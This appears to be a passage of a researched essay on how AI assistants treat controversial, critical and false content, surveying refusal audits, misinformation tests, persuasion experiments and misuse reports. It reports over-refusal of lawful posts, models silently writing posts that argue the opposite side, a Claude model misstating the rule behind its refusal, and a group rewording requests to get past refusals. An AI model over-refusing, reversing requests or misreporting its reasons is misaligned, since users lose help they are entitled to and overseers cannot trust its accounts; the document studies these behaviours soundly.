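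Researchers usually send an assistant a fixed set of prompts and sort the answers by hand or with another model. To detect unequal treatment, they send pairs of requests that differ only in the side the user takes or the country the user names. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently, some studies send each prompt several times. Results also depend on how a study sorts the answers. If a user asks for a post against a new tax and gets one in favour of it, one study may count that as a refusal and another as an answer.

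### Refusals of controversial posts

*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) reports an early test by The Future of Free Speech, which sent 28 prompts to each of five chatbots. Ten prompts asked what arguments people make for a controversial view, such as that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments. The other 18 asked for a Facebook post taking a side. On average, the chatbots failed to produce what was requested for 41 percent of the prompts. They supplied the arguments 94 percent of the time but the posts only 39 percent. Anthropic's Claude 2 answered all ten requests for arguments and wrote none of the posts.

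The scoring was lenient. The researchers counted an answer as acceptable when Pi, Inflection's chatbot, gave 55 words to the arguments against transgender women's participation and 92 words to rebutting them.

OpenAI's tool for checking content against its usage policies flagged one of the 28 prompts, but ChatGPT had refused eight. This is fairly good evidence of over-refusal, though the tool mainly checks for categories such as hate and violence and does not cover every rule.

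The chatbots treated the paired posts unequally. Four of the five would write in favour of transgender women's participation, and none would write against it. Three would write that Covid-19 did not leak from a Chinese laboratory but would not write that it did. The laboratory leak was the closest this test came to a question of fact, but the answer was unsettled, so refusing to argue one side is different from refusing to write something known to be false.

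The Future of Free Speech repeated the exercise in August and September 2025, giving eight models 64 prompts each. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) again counted answers that added counterarguments as accepted and answers that contradicted the request as refused.

| Model | Arguments supplied | Posts written | All prompts | Same company in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
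| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

The comparison with 2024 is rough because the researchers more than doubled the number of prompts and switched from the companies' websites to their APIs. But Claude went from writing no posts to writing more than half, a change that is hard to attribute to the choice of prompts. Only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

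The researchers chose the topics, wrote only in English and sent each prompt once, so a difference of a few points between two models means little. All the prompts were lawful and concerned matters such as colonial guilt, reparations and who is responsible for the war in Ukraine. A European court would treat most claims on these topics as value judgments.

### Posts that argue the other side

In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, a companion chapter in the same report, Greene and Shapiro (2025) sampled 50 headlines from 30 American news sources and had models turn them into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each side, which gave 1,056 responses per model.

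No model refused a request, but some wrote posts that argued the opposite of what the prompt asked for. When asked for a "no" post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 each wrote a "yes" post 22 percent of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, they wrote a "no" post 11 and 13 percent of the time, respectively. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always took the requested side. DeepSeek was asked for a post accusing China of destabilising the Middle East by supplying Iran with missile fuel materials, and wrote one saying that China adheres strictly to international law. GPT-4o reversed four of the five posts that were supposed to argue against free speech principles.

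The judge in this study was GPT-4o itself, which agreed with human coders 89 percent of the time. Its mistakes could explain some of the reversals but not all of them, since the same judge found almost none in Gemini's posts.

The two 2025 studies disagree less than they seem to. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues would have counted a reversed post as a refusal, while Greene and Shapiro counted it separately. A reversal can be worse for the user than a refusal, because the user gets no notice of it. Someone who asks for a post against public broadcasting will notice if the text praises it, but a program that writes and publishes hundreds of posts automatically may publish the reversed ones undetected.

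### Criticism of governments

The largest of these studies is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 the Board put seven requests to ten models from six companies, including Meta. The requests named leaders and institutions in ten places. In five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising the government. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

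The Board sent each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. People labelled 1,090 of them, and the Board used those labels to build automatic classifiers for the rest. It then had two reviewers check each of 390 further responses without seeing the classifiers' decisions. The classifiers matched the reviewers' final verdict 97 percent of the time, so classification errors are unlikely to explain the main result.

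Two of the requests asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14 percent of these requests about the permissive places and 34 percent about the restrictive ones. Only some models showed this gap.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
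| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests but treated the two groups alike. If its rules allow such flyers, it over-refused. Google's two models behaved quite differently, so a company's published policy is a poor guide to what a given model will write.

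Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. One reply declining to write a flyer against Turkey's president included the sentence "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." The flyers against Trump contradict this, so the model made a false statement in its own voice about the rule it was following. The honesty provisions in Anthropic's constitution are meant to prevent such statements. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it refused.

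It is unclear why models refused more often for places that restrict speech. They may have learned this from their training data, or developers may have introduced it in later training, on purpose or by accident. Local law does not fully explain the difference, because Taiwan protects speech strongly but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. The Board's estimate is also imprecise because the sample included only ten places. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, it estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a range from 2.75 to 27.

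The Board concludes that the models apply restrictive laws outside the countries that made them, and that a protester in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer against the Chinese government. Its flyer prompt supports this only in part. The queries came from an Australian internet address, but a model used through an API doesn't normally receive the user's location. The prompt also said that the protest was taking place in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably infer that somebody in Bangkok would hand out the flyer and might go to prison for it. It is debatable whether that risk justifies a refusal, since the person taking it has presumably thought about it. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest, and most models refused limericks less often than flyers.

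Other requests in the study were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a government. The models declined 41 percent of these for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. Their explanations mentioned "risk" in 57 percent of those cases, compared with 12 percent for the permissive places.

The language of a question can affect a chatbot's answer as much as the country it concerns. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a *Nature* study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is generally not considered one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence the models.

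### Models tested against their makers' documents

*SpecEval* measured models against what their own developers had published, whereas the studies described so far measured them against free-speech principles. The researchers took 118 statements from three behaviour documents and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each one, 2,360 in total. They ran these on 16 models from six developers.

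The main result comes from having each company's model answer prompts based on that company's document, then judge whether its own answers complied. Anthropic's model passed 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. A model may miss the same faults when grading its answers as it did when writing them, but averaging the scores from three companies' judge models gave similar results. The percentages don't show how often models break their rules in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose a mix of prompts that models handled well and badly.

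The judges sometimes applied a rule too literally. One statement in OpenAI's document required the assistant to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR on someone who needed it. A judge could make the same mistake with Anthropic's ban on false scientific information.

The audit is also dated. It used Anthropic's 2023 constitution, an early 2025 edition of the Model Spec, and rules that Google's researchers wrote in 2022 for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow. The newest models it tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

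Companies run their own tests on newer models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 600 prompts based on the election rules in its usage policy. Half were harmful, such as attempts to get Claude to write election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent, or about one mistake in 600.

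The design is good because it measures both forbidden writing and over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would score only 50 percent. However, Anthropic wrote the rule and the prompts and decided which answers were appropriate. The result shows that Claude can distinguish the cases Anthropic considers clear, but it is weaker evidence about borderline ones, such as the resident's careless claim about what a school tax would fund. Even a perfect score on 300 harmful prompts can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent on similar requests, which would mean many failures during a national campaign.

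Claude did less well in simulated conversations where a determined user built up an influence operation step by step, with fake personas and invented content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent. Anthropic also tested whether its models could run such a campaign on their own. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half.

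A model's measured refusal rate depends heavily on who picks the prompts. According to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for an earlier model. When the Oversight Board asked a Llama 4 model for flyers and limericks about restrictive governments, the model refused 30 percent of the requests. Both figures can be correct, because a company can test only the topics it thinks of, and Meta may not have thought to include prompts about the king of Cambodia.

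Outside researchers could check these results if companies published their prompts and scoring rules. Anthropic has published them for a separate test of political even-handedness, on which the same two models scored 95 and 96 percent. It is also working with The Future of Free Speech and two other organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

### Repeating false claims

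Tests with claims known to be false come mainly from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard takes ten false claims from the news and puts each to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a "malicious" prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links this to developers having made the chatbots answer more prompts and given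 them access to the web.

If the remaining answers were all correct, the share of prompts that got a correct answer also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 percent. So the chatbots became less accurate when they answered, but users got the truth more often because so few questions went unanswered. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than none. OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer below no answer, which suggests that the change could be for the worse.

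By January 2026 the rate had fallen somewhat. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put it at more than 28 percent for 11 chatbots. The claims change with the news, so part of the difference may come from changes in how difficult they are.

NewsGuard's overall rate combines the chatbots' own false assertions with falsehoods they drafted in response to malicious prompts, so it can't show which were more common.

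A later test avoided the problem by leaving out malicious prompts. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each story, and in mid-July they asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions. All six corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

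On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so partly useful answers could count as failures. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. It did not say until its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Google objected that many of the failures gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

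NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, which few other audits have done. The chatbots left a false story entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above search results did so more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered. Users might have done worse with a search engine than with a chatbot that is wrong a quarter of the time.

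Companies often dispute which version of a model an audit has tested. When the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found chatbots repeating false claims, Google replied that the study had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims. Full Fact noted that outsiders can't tell which version people are using in apps or online. Most of the refusal studies have the same problem because they also used developer channels. The Oversight Board also switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters, so the refusals it counted came from the models themselves.

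### Lawful falsehoods that nobody tested

The audits by NewsGuard and NPR are fairly strong evidence that leading chatbots still failed in 2026 on roughly a quarter of questions built around false stories in the news. This rate is much higher than for ordinary questions because the auditors choose stories that are already circulating and often have few reliable sources to contradict them.

The refusal studies don't show how often assistants decline to write lawful falsehoods, because their prompts mostly concerned opinions. A model might refuse to argue for reparations but agree to write, falsely, that ten thousand people came to a parade, or do the reverse. Anthropic's election test comes closest to measuring this, because its harmful prompts included requests for election misinformation. American courts have struck down laws against much speech of that kind, so Claude's near-perfect score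 probably includes refusals to write some falsehoods that an American could lawfully publish. Under Anthropic's rules, these refusals are correct.

Evidence on satire is just as thin. The Oversight Board used limericks to test whether models would mock a leader, and counted a flattering poem as a refusal. It also asked for a limerick depicting or endorsing violence against a leader or institution. Most models nearly always declined, but Grok 4 Fast wrote one 35 percent of the time. No reader would mistake a limerick for a news report, so these requests don't show how an assistant handles satire that looks like fact.

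Paired requests could fill both gaps. A researcher could ask for the senator's invented remark about libraries once for a humour site and once for a page designed like a local newspaper. The researcher could also ask for the parade post with and without telling the assistant that only eight hundred people came. An assistant that wrote the post both times would be ignoring what the user had told it, while one that refused both times would be treating a user who may have made an honest mistake like one who had admitted to lying.

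## Whether assistants should be stricter than the law

The parade's organiser may lawfully publish her false crowd figure in the United States, but Anthropic's policy forbids her to use Claude to write it. Jaffer (2021) notes in *Liars in High Places* that Americans lie on their résumés, in dating profiles and in memoirs, and that the First Amendment lets most of them do so without fear of the government. Courts tolerate these lies because things tend to go wrong when governments punish speech. An assistant's refusal differs from a fine or a prison sentence, so the courts' reasons may not apply to it.

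The answer also depends on whose speech a rule restricts. A user who wants the truth loses nothing when an assistant refuses to assert falsehoods in its own voice, but a refusal to draft them denies the user help with something she is entitled to say.

### The law's reasons, applied to a refusal

American courts distrust officials who decide what is true, because officials can use that power against their critics. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* applies this distrust to chatbot regulation. It argues that a state with the power to decide which messages are too dangerous to hear will almost certainly abuse it, and that adults can judge even false ideas for themselves. But FIRE is arguing against laws and lawsuits. A company that declines to write a sentence can't fine or jail the user, who can write it herself or try another assistant. Lecture material from UCLA School of Law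 makes a similar distinction between private citizens, who need ample room to be wrong, and a government, which has special obligations when it speaks. A company that writes for millions of citizens doesn't fit well into either category.

The main objection to treating chatbot refusals as a private matter is that so many people use chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). A writer rejected by one newspaper can try hundreds of others, but if three or four AI companies adopt the same rule on vaccine side effects, most people will get the same refusal wherever they ask. In *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (Index on Censorship, 2025), Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, who co-wrote two of the refusal studies, warns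 that heavy restrictions on chatbots would narrow the range of perspectives people can obtain.

Downloadable models with no rule on falsehood weaken this objection for people able to run them, but not for people who rely on the assistant that came with their phone. The objection is also weak for false voting dates, which nobody needs, but stronger for unpopular views of history, because a shared refusal to argue them would leave many people without help in a real debate. Free-speech doctrine's distrust of officials applies in full if governments tell companies what to refuse, as Chinese regulators openly do.

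An assistant's refusal chills speech less than the threat of legal damages does, because the user loses only one draft and a few seconds, whereas $500,000 was at stake in *Sullivan*. The threat of suspension has an effect closer to that of a court judgment. A historian who relies on Claude every day may stop asking about Holocaust denial if a flagged request could get her account suspended.

A chilling effect can also apply to developers. Unlike a newspaper, which earns something from each true story, a developer earns almost nothing from any one request, but a single embarrassing answer can bring a scandal or a lawsuit. Developers therefore have an incentive to train models to refuse to help with any accusation against an official, even a true one.

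Counterspeech exposed Xavier Alvarez because he lied at a public meeting, but nobody else hears what an assistant tells one user. Jonathan Hall, who independently reviews Britain's terrorism laws, told Index on Censorship that chatbots advise people in their bedrooms, where others "can't disagree with it". This is a good reason to hold an assistant's own assertions to a stricter standard than a politician's speech. It gives less support to refusing to write drafts for users, because critics can respond to a draft once it is published.

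An assistant can also supply the counterspeech itself. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, when the public knew little for certain. The participants were 472 and 1,042 American adults, respectively, who held conspiratorial views of these events. Some talked with a model instructed to reduce their belief, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest talked with the model about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell about 7 points further after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated one, and about 6 points further than after the list.

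The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked with the debunking model were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. The conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting. Even so, an assistant that ended the conversation whenever a user mentioned a conspiracy theory would give up the immediate benefit.

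Judging truth is harder for an assistant than for a court. A court hears evidence from both sides for months, whereas an assistant has a few seconds and hears only the user. Official guidance also changes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public Covid-19 was not airborne, but it later revised this guidance. An assistant trained to reject claims that contradicted health authorities would have refused to help write a leaflet saying the virus was airborne, which turned out to be right. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses the same episode. It suggests that in mid-2020 a strict truthfulness rule would have been harder to satisfy for a health agency that wanted an AI to say the virus was airborne than for a carmaker quoting fuel consumption.

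Sometimes an assistant doesn't have to judge whether a claim is false, because the user has already admitted it. The user who asks for the parade post, for example, admits that eight hundred people came. A rule limited to falsehoods that the user has admitted or that an official source can confirm, such as a wrong election date, avoids most of the difficulty of judging what is true.

### Author or conduit

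A telephone company isn't responsible for its callers' lies, and Section 230 gives platforms similar protection, but an assistant composes the text itself. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) agree with other scholars that companies providing language models are not "mere conduits", because their systems create content. Tanya Goodin, who runs an ethics advisory firm, told Index on Censorship that developers design the chatbot, build it and choose its training data, so they have to take responsibility for it. Hall disagreed because he thinks the output depends so heavily on the user's prompts that it is hard to see how an engineer could be liable for it.

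Each view is right about some requests. If a user asks for a post that makes the parade sound big and the assistant comes up with "ten thousand", the assistant is the source of the falsehood. It is closer to a writing tool when the user pastes in a sentence that already contains that figure and asks the assistant to fix the spelling.

An assistant may be best compared to a human ghostwriter, who can refuse to write a lawful lie without anyone calling it censorship. Evans and colleagues point out that it is hard to hire people to lie, since any of them might expose the person who hired them. Automation removes that obstacle, and an assistant that sometimes refuses would partly restore it. But a model that misunderstands novelists does more harm than a ghostwriter who makes the same mistake, because it turns away all of them rather than one client.

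Novelists, debating students, teachers who set exercises on propaganda and psychologists who study it all need false sentences. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) supports such uses, stating that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. Evans and colleagues argue that most of these uses are compatible with a strict rule, because the sentences in a story aren't false claims if the assistant first says that it is a story. They concede that this doesn't work where the audience must not know, as in undercover police work, and suggest narrow exceptions, perhaps with a court order. Deadpan satire also fails if it is announced, but requiring a court order for it would be unreasonable.

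### What experiments on persuasion found

Stricter rules make more sense if assistants are unusually good at persuading people of falsehoods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 models told to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. A model with web access then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

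Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Of eight persuasion strategies, filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, and was 27 percent more persuasive than simply instructing the model to persuade.

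A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use information, with 62 percent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Another model, Llama 3.1, became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive when told to fabricate information. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. If so, a developer could insist on accuracy without making its assistant much worse at honest advocacy.

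Volume and speed also explain why AI is more persuasive than skilled people. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 6,923 participants, AI models outperformed 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then coached the debaters against the AI and limited a model to human speed and length, and the model's advantage disappeared. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

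Those studies mostly concerned policy, on which reasonable people differ. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instead studied conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model told to argue either for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

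| Model | Belief when told to promote the theory | Belief when told to debunk it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard GPT-4o promoted the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where the researchers told it to. Telling it to use only accurate arguments reduced the increase in belief by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. When it argued for the theory, it still raised belief by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A rule against false statements would not cover such text, but Anthropic's wording on "misleading" information would.

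Unlike the other three recent models in the study, GPT-5.2 argued against the theories in 62.5 percent of conversations when it was told to promote them and allowed to invent evidence, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't argue for conspiracy theories. But such a model can also resist legitimate requests, like those of these researchers, who corrected the false claims with participants afterwards.

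In the first experiment, those corrections brought belief to about 6 points below where it had started. Participants were also more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. Conversations promoting a theory had little effect on whether people said they would post in its favour, while debunking conversations cut the share who would by 23.9 percentage points. However, these were mock posts that nobody published.

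It is uncertain how much of this happens outside experiments. Participants in the 2025 political study could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, yet they averaged seven, which suggests some interest. But Hackenburg and colleagues themselves caution that people may not sustain long, fact-filled arguments about politics with an assistant in their own time.

### How far real influence operations reached

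Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six.

Most of the content attracted little or no attention from real people. Anthropic traced one operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, which it says used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Anthropic found no sign that the material spread beyond the network and gave the operation a rating of two. In another operation, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false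 stories for livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy. Anthropic rated this operation three because similar videos appeared on several platforms.

The operations with the widest real audiences already had a broadcaster. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare stories for Radio Lengo Songo, which aired such material daily, and Anthropic rated this operation four. Other users supplied material to Russian state outlets such as Sputnik and RT. Even so, a Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

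On this evidence, most propagandists have more trouble finding an audience than producing text, so refusing to write a false post probably prevents less deception than the persuasion experiments imply. But the evidence is limited because Anthropic selected notable cases, knows only about the operations it caught, and can't directly observe what happens to content once it leaves Claude. It also stopped some operations before they could build an audience, so low reach is partly a result of enforcement.

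A falsehood can do great damage with a small audience. The operator in the Central African Republic also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, which may have mattered more than blocking many headlines that nobody read. The operator then used anonymous sources instead.

Refusals are less effective against users who disguise what they want. A group building a platform to manipulate Malaysian elections, with about a thousand fake accounts, presented it as a defence against disinformation. When Claude refused some requests, the group negotiated milder wording and kept building. A filter strict enough to stop them might also stop people who actually fight disinformation, because both groups ask for similar things.

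### The arithmetic of a filter

Because the user's intent is usually hidden, any filter will block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests for posts containing doubtful claims, and 2 percent of them are harmful. A filter that catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 10 percent of the rest would stop 1,800 harmful requests and 9,800 legitimate ones, so fewer than one refusal in six would be correct. The filter is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful use outweighs about 5.4 wrongful refusals.

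These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the share of requests that are harmful. The next table uses the same filter and changes only that share.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Wrongful refusals per harmful request stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,990 | 111 |
| 0.5% | 450 | 9,950 | 22 |
| 2% | 1,800 | 9,800 | 5.4 |
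| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1 |
| 20% | 18,000 | 8,000 | 0.4 |

A filter that is sensible for one subject can be absurd for another. Few people who ask for a realistic notice with the wrong election date have a good reason, so a large share of those requests is probably harmful, and each notice that fools someone could keep them from voting. Nearly everyone who asks for an inflated crowd figure is harmless, and the few who aren't do little damage.

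Better accuracy helps as well. With 2 percent of requests harmful, reducing wrongful blocks from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower the number of wrongful refusals per harmful request stopped from 5.4 to about 0.5. But stopping a request does not always prevent the harm. If three out of four harmful users write the text themselves or get it from another model, the filter prevents only 450 harmful uses, and at the 10 percent rate each would have to outweigh about 22 wrongful refusals. Legitimate users can go elsewhere too, so refusing them does less harm, although a teacher with a lesson to prepare is likely to give up sooner than a paid propagandist.

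### Proposals for a stricter standard

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements unacceptably likely to be false when a contemporary system could feasibly have recognised this. The proposal takes the idea of negligence from libel law but disregards whether a statement hurt anyone. The standard could rise as systems improve. Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on disputed statements afterwards. Adjudicators would consider what information the system had and what current AI can understand, but not why the system made the statement.

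"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) argues that standards should target truthfulness rather than honesty because it is hard to establish what a model believes. An honesty rule might also reward a developer whose model sincerely believes convenient falsehoods. The paper argues that AI can be held to a higher standard than people because its statements are easier to check and the rule does not restrict human speech. This is convincing for an assistant's own assertions but less so for drafts it writes for users, which are the users' speech.

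A political faction could take control of the adjudicators, or today's accepted views could become permanent. Evans and colleagues take these dangers seriously and want the rules to target only egregious untruths and leave AI systems free to propose alternative theories. That would limit the damage, but somebody would still have to decide which untruths are egregious.

Wachter and colleagues worry less about glaring inventions than about "careless speech", their term for confident, plausible answers with small errors, oversimplifications or biased selections. The damage to science, education and public debate builds up slowly, and no one person suffers enough to sue. They found that EU law imposes duties to tell the truth on particular sectors and professions, but no general duty. They therefore propose legally requiring language model providers to minimise careless speech through open, democratic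 processes and a plurality of sources rather than a single authority on truth. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter says that current incentives favour limiting developers' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful.

In 2024 Wachter and colleagues doubted that the Digital Services Act would apply to companies such as OpenAI. The European Commission's designation of ChatGPT has since confirmed that the Act covers its search function, but the Act still imposes no general duty of accuracy. Wachter and colleagues propose such a duty, though a regulator would struggle to enforce it because an oversimplified answer may be what a ten-year-old needs and, as they admit, the harms are difficult to measure.

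In *Liars*, a book about lies told by people, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein argues that free societies must generally allow falsehoods but should regulate those that truly endanger health, safety or the public's capacity to govern itself. He thinks governments and private institutions such as Facebook currently allow far too many lies. *Liar Liar First Amendment on Fire?*, a review in Persuasion, calls the book's two goals contradictory.

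Sunstein's more detailed framework softens the conflict by grading falsehoods. In *Does the First Amendment Protect Falsehoods?* (2022), he considers whether the speaker was lying, reckless, negligent or reasonably mistaken, and how large, how likely and how soon the harm would be. In a companion essay, *A Framework for Regulating Falsehoods* (2022), he uses the same four factors and concludes that current constitutional law fails to strike the right balance. An assistant usually can't tell a liar from someone who is mistaken, but it could use the factors about harm, because it can tell that a fake cancer cure is more dangerous than an inflated crowd count. Under this framework, the parade post is a deliberate lie that does little or no harm, so the case for refusing it is weak.

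In *Speech Matters* (2014), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives a reason for strictness that doesn't depend on harm. She argues that people can know one another's minds only if they can rely on sincere speech, and that lies damage this reliance even when nobody loses money. A liar conceals her thoughts instead of sharing them, so Shiffrin thinks freedom of speech gives deliberate lies little protection in principle, though she sees practical reasons for the state to hold back. Fiction is different because the audience knows not to presume it is true. On this view, the organiser's post is wrong even if every reader is indifferent to it. How the argument applies to an assistant's own assertions is less clear, because we don't know whether a model has a mind for its words to reveal, but users still need to be able to rely on those words.

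### Alternatives to refusal

When the assistant knows the facts, correcting an error inconveniences the user less than refusing the request. It can write the organiser a cheerful post with the figure of eight hundred and tell her it changed the number. It has to tell her, because changing it silently would have the same fault as the posts that argued the opposite of what the user requested.

Labels are easy to add but give readers little protection. As Wachter and colleagues point out about the EU's disclosure rules, readers who know that a machine produced a text still don't know whether it is true. A specific note, such as "the official count was 800", is more useful to the person who requested the draft, but a person who wants to deceive the public will delete it before posting.

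Refusing false content only when it is requested at scale fits the evidence better, because AI's advantage over the debaters came from volume. The operator in Bangladesh ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" that requested headlines in batches of fifteen. An assistant could write one false headline for a media-studies class and still refuse that program's requests. OpenAI's limit on campaign messages is based on scale, but it also blocks accurate messages. A narrower version would apply only to content that is false or disguises its source. Determined users can split the work among accounts, as this operator did, so the company has to look for links between accounts.

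The company can also let doubtful requests through and act against accounts later. American law has long preferred punishing speech afterward to blocking it in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a court order that had shut a scandal sheet, but the officials the paper had attacked could still sue for libel. Waiting also lets an investigator look at months of requests and at what appeared online. Publishing nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other helped expose LKM's network.

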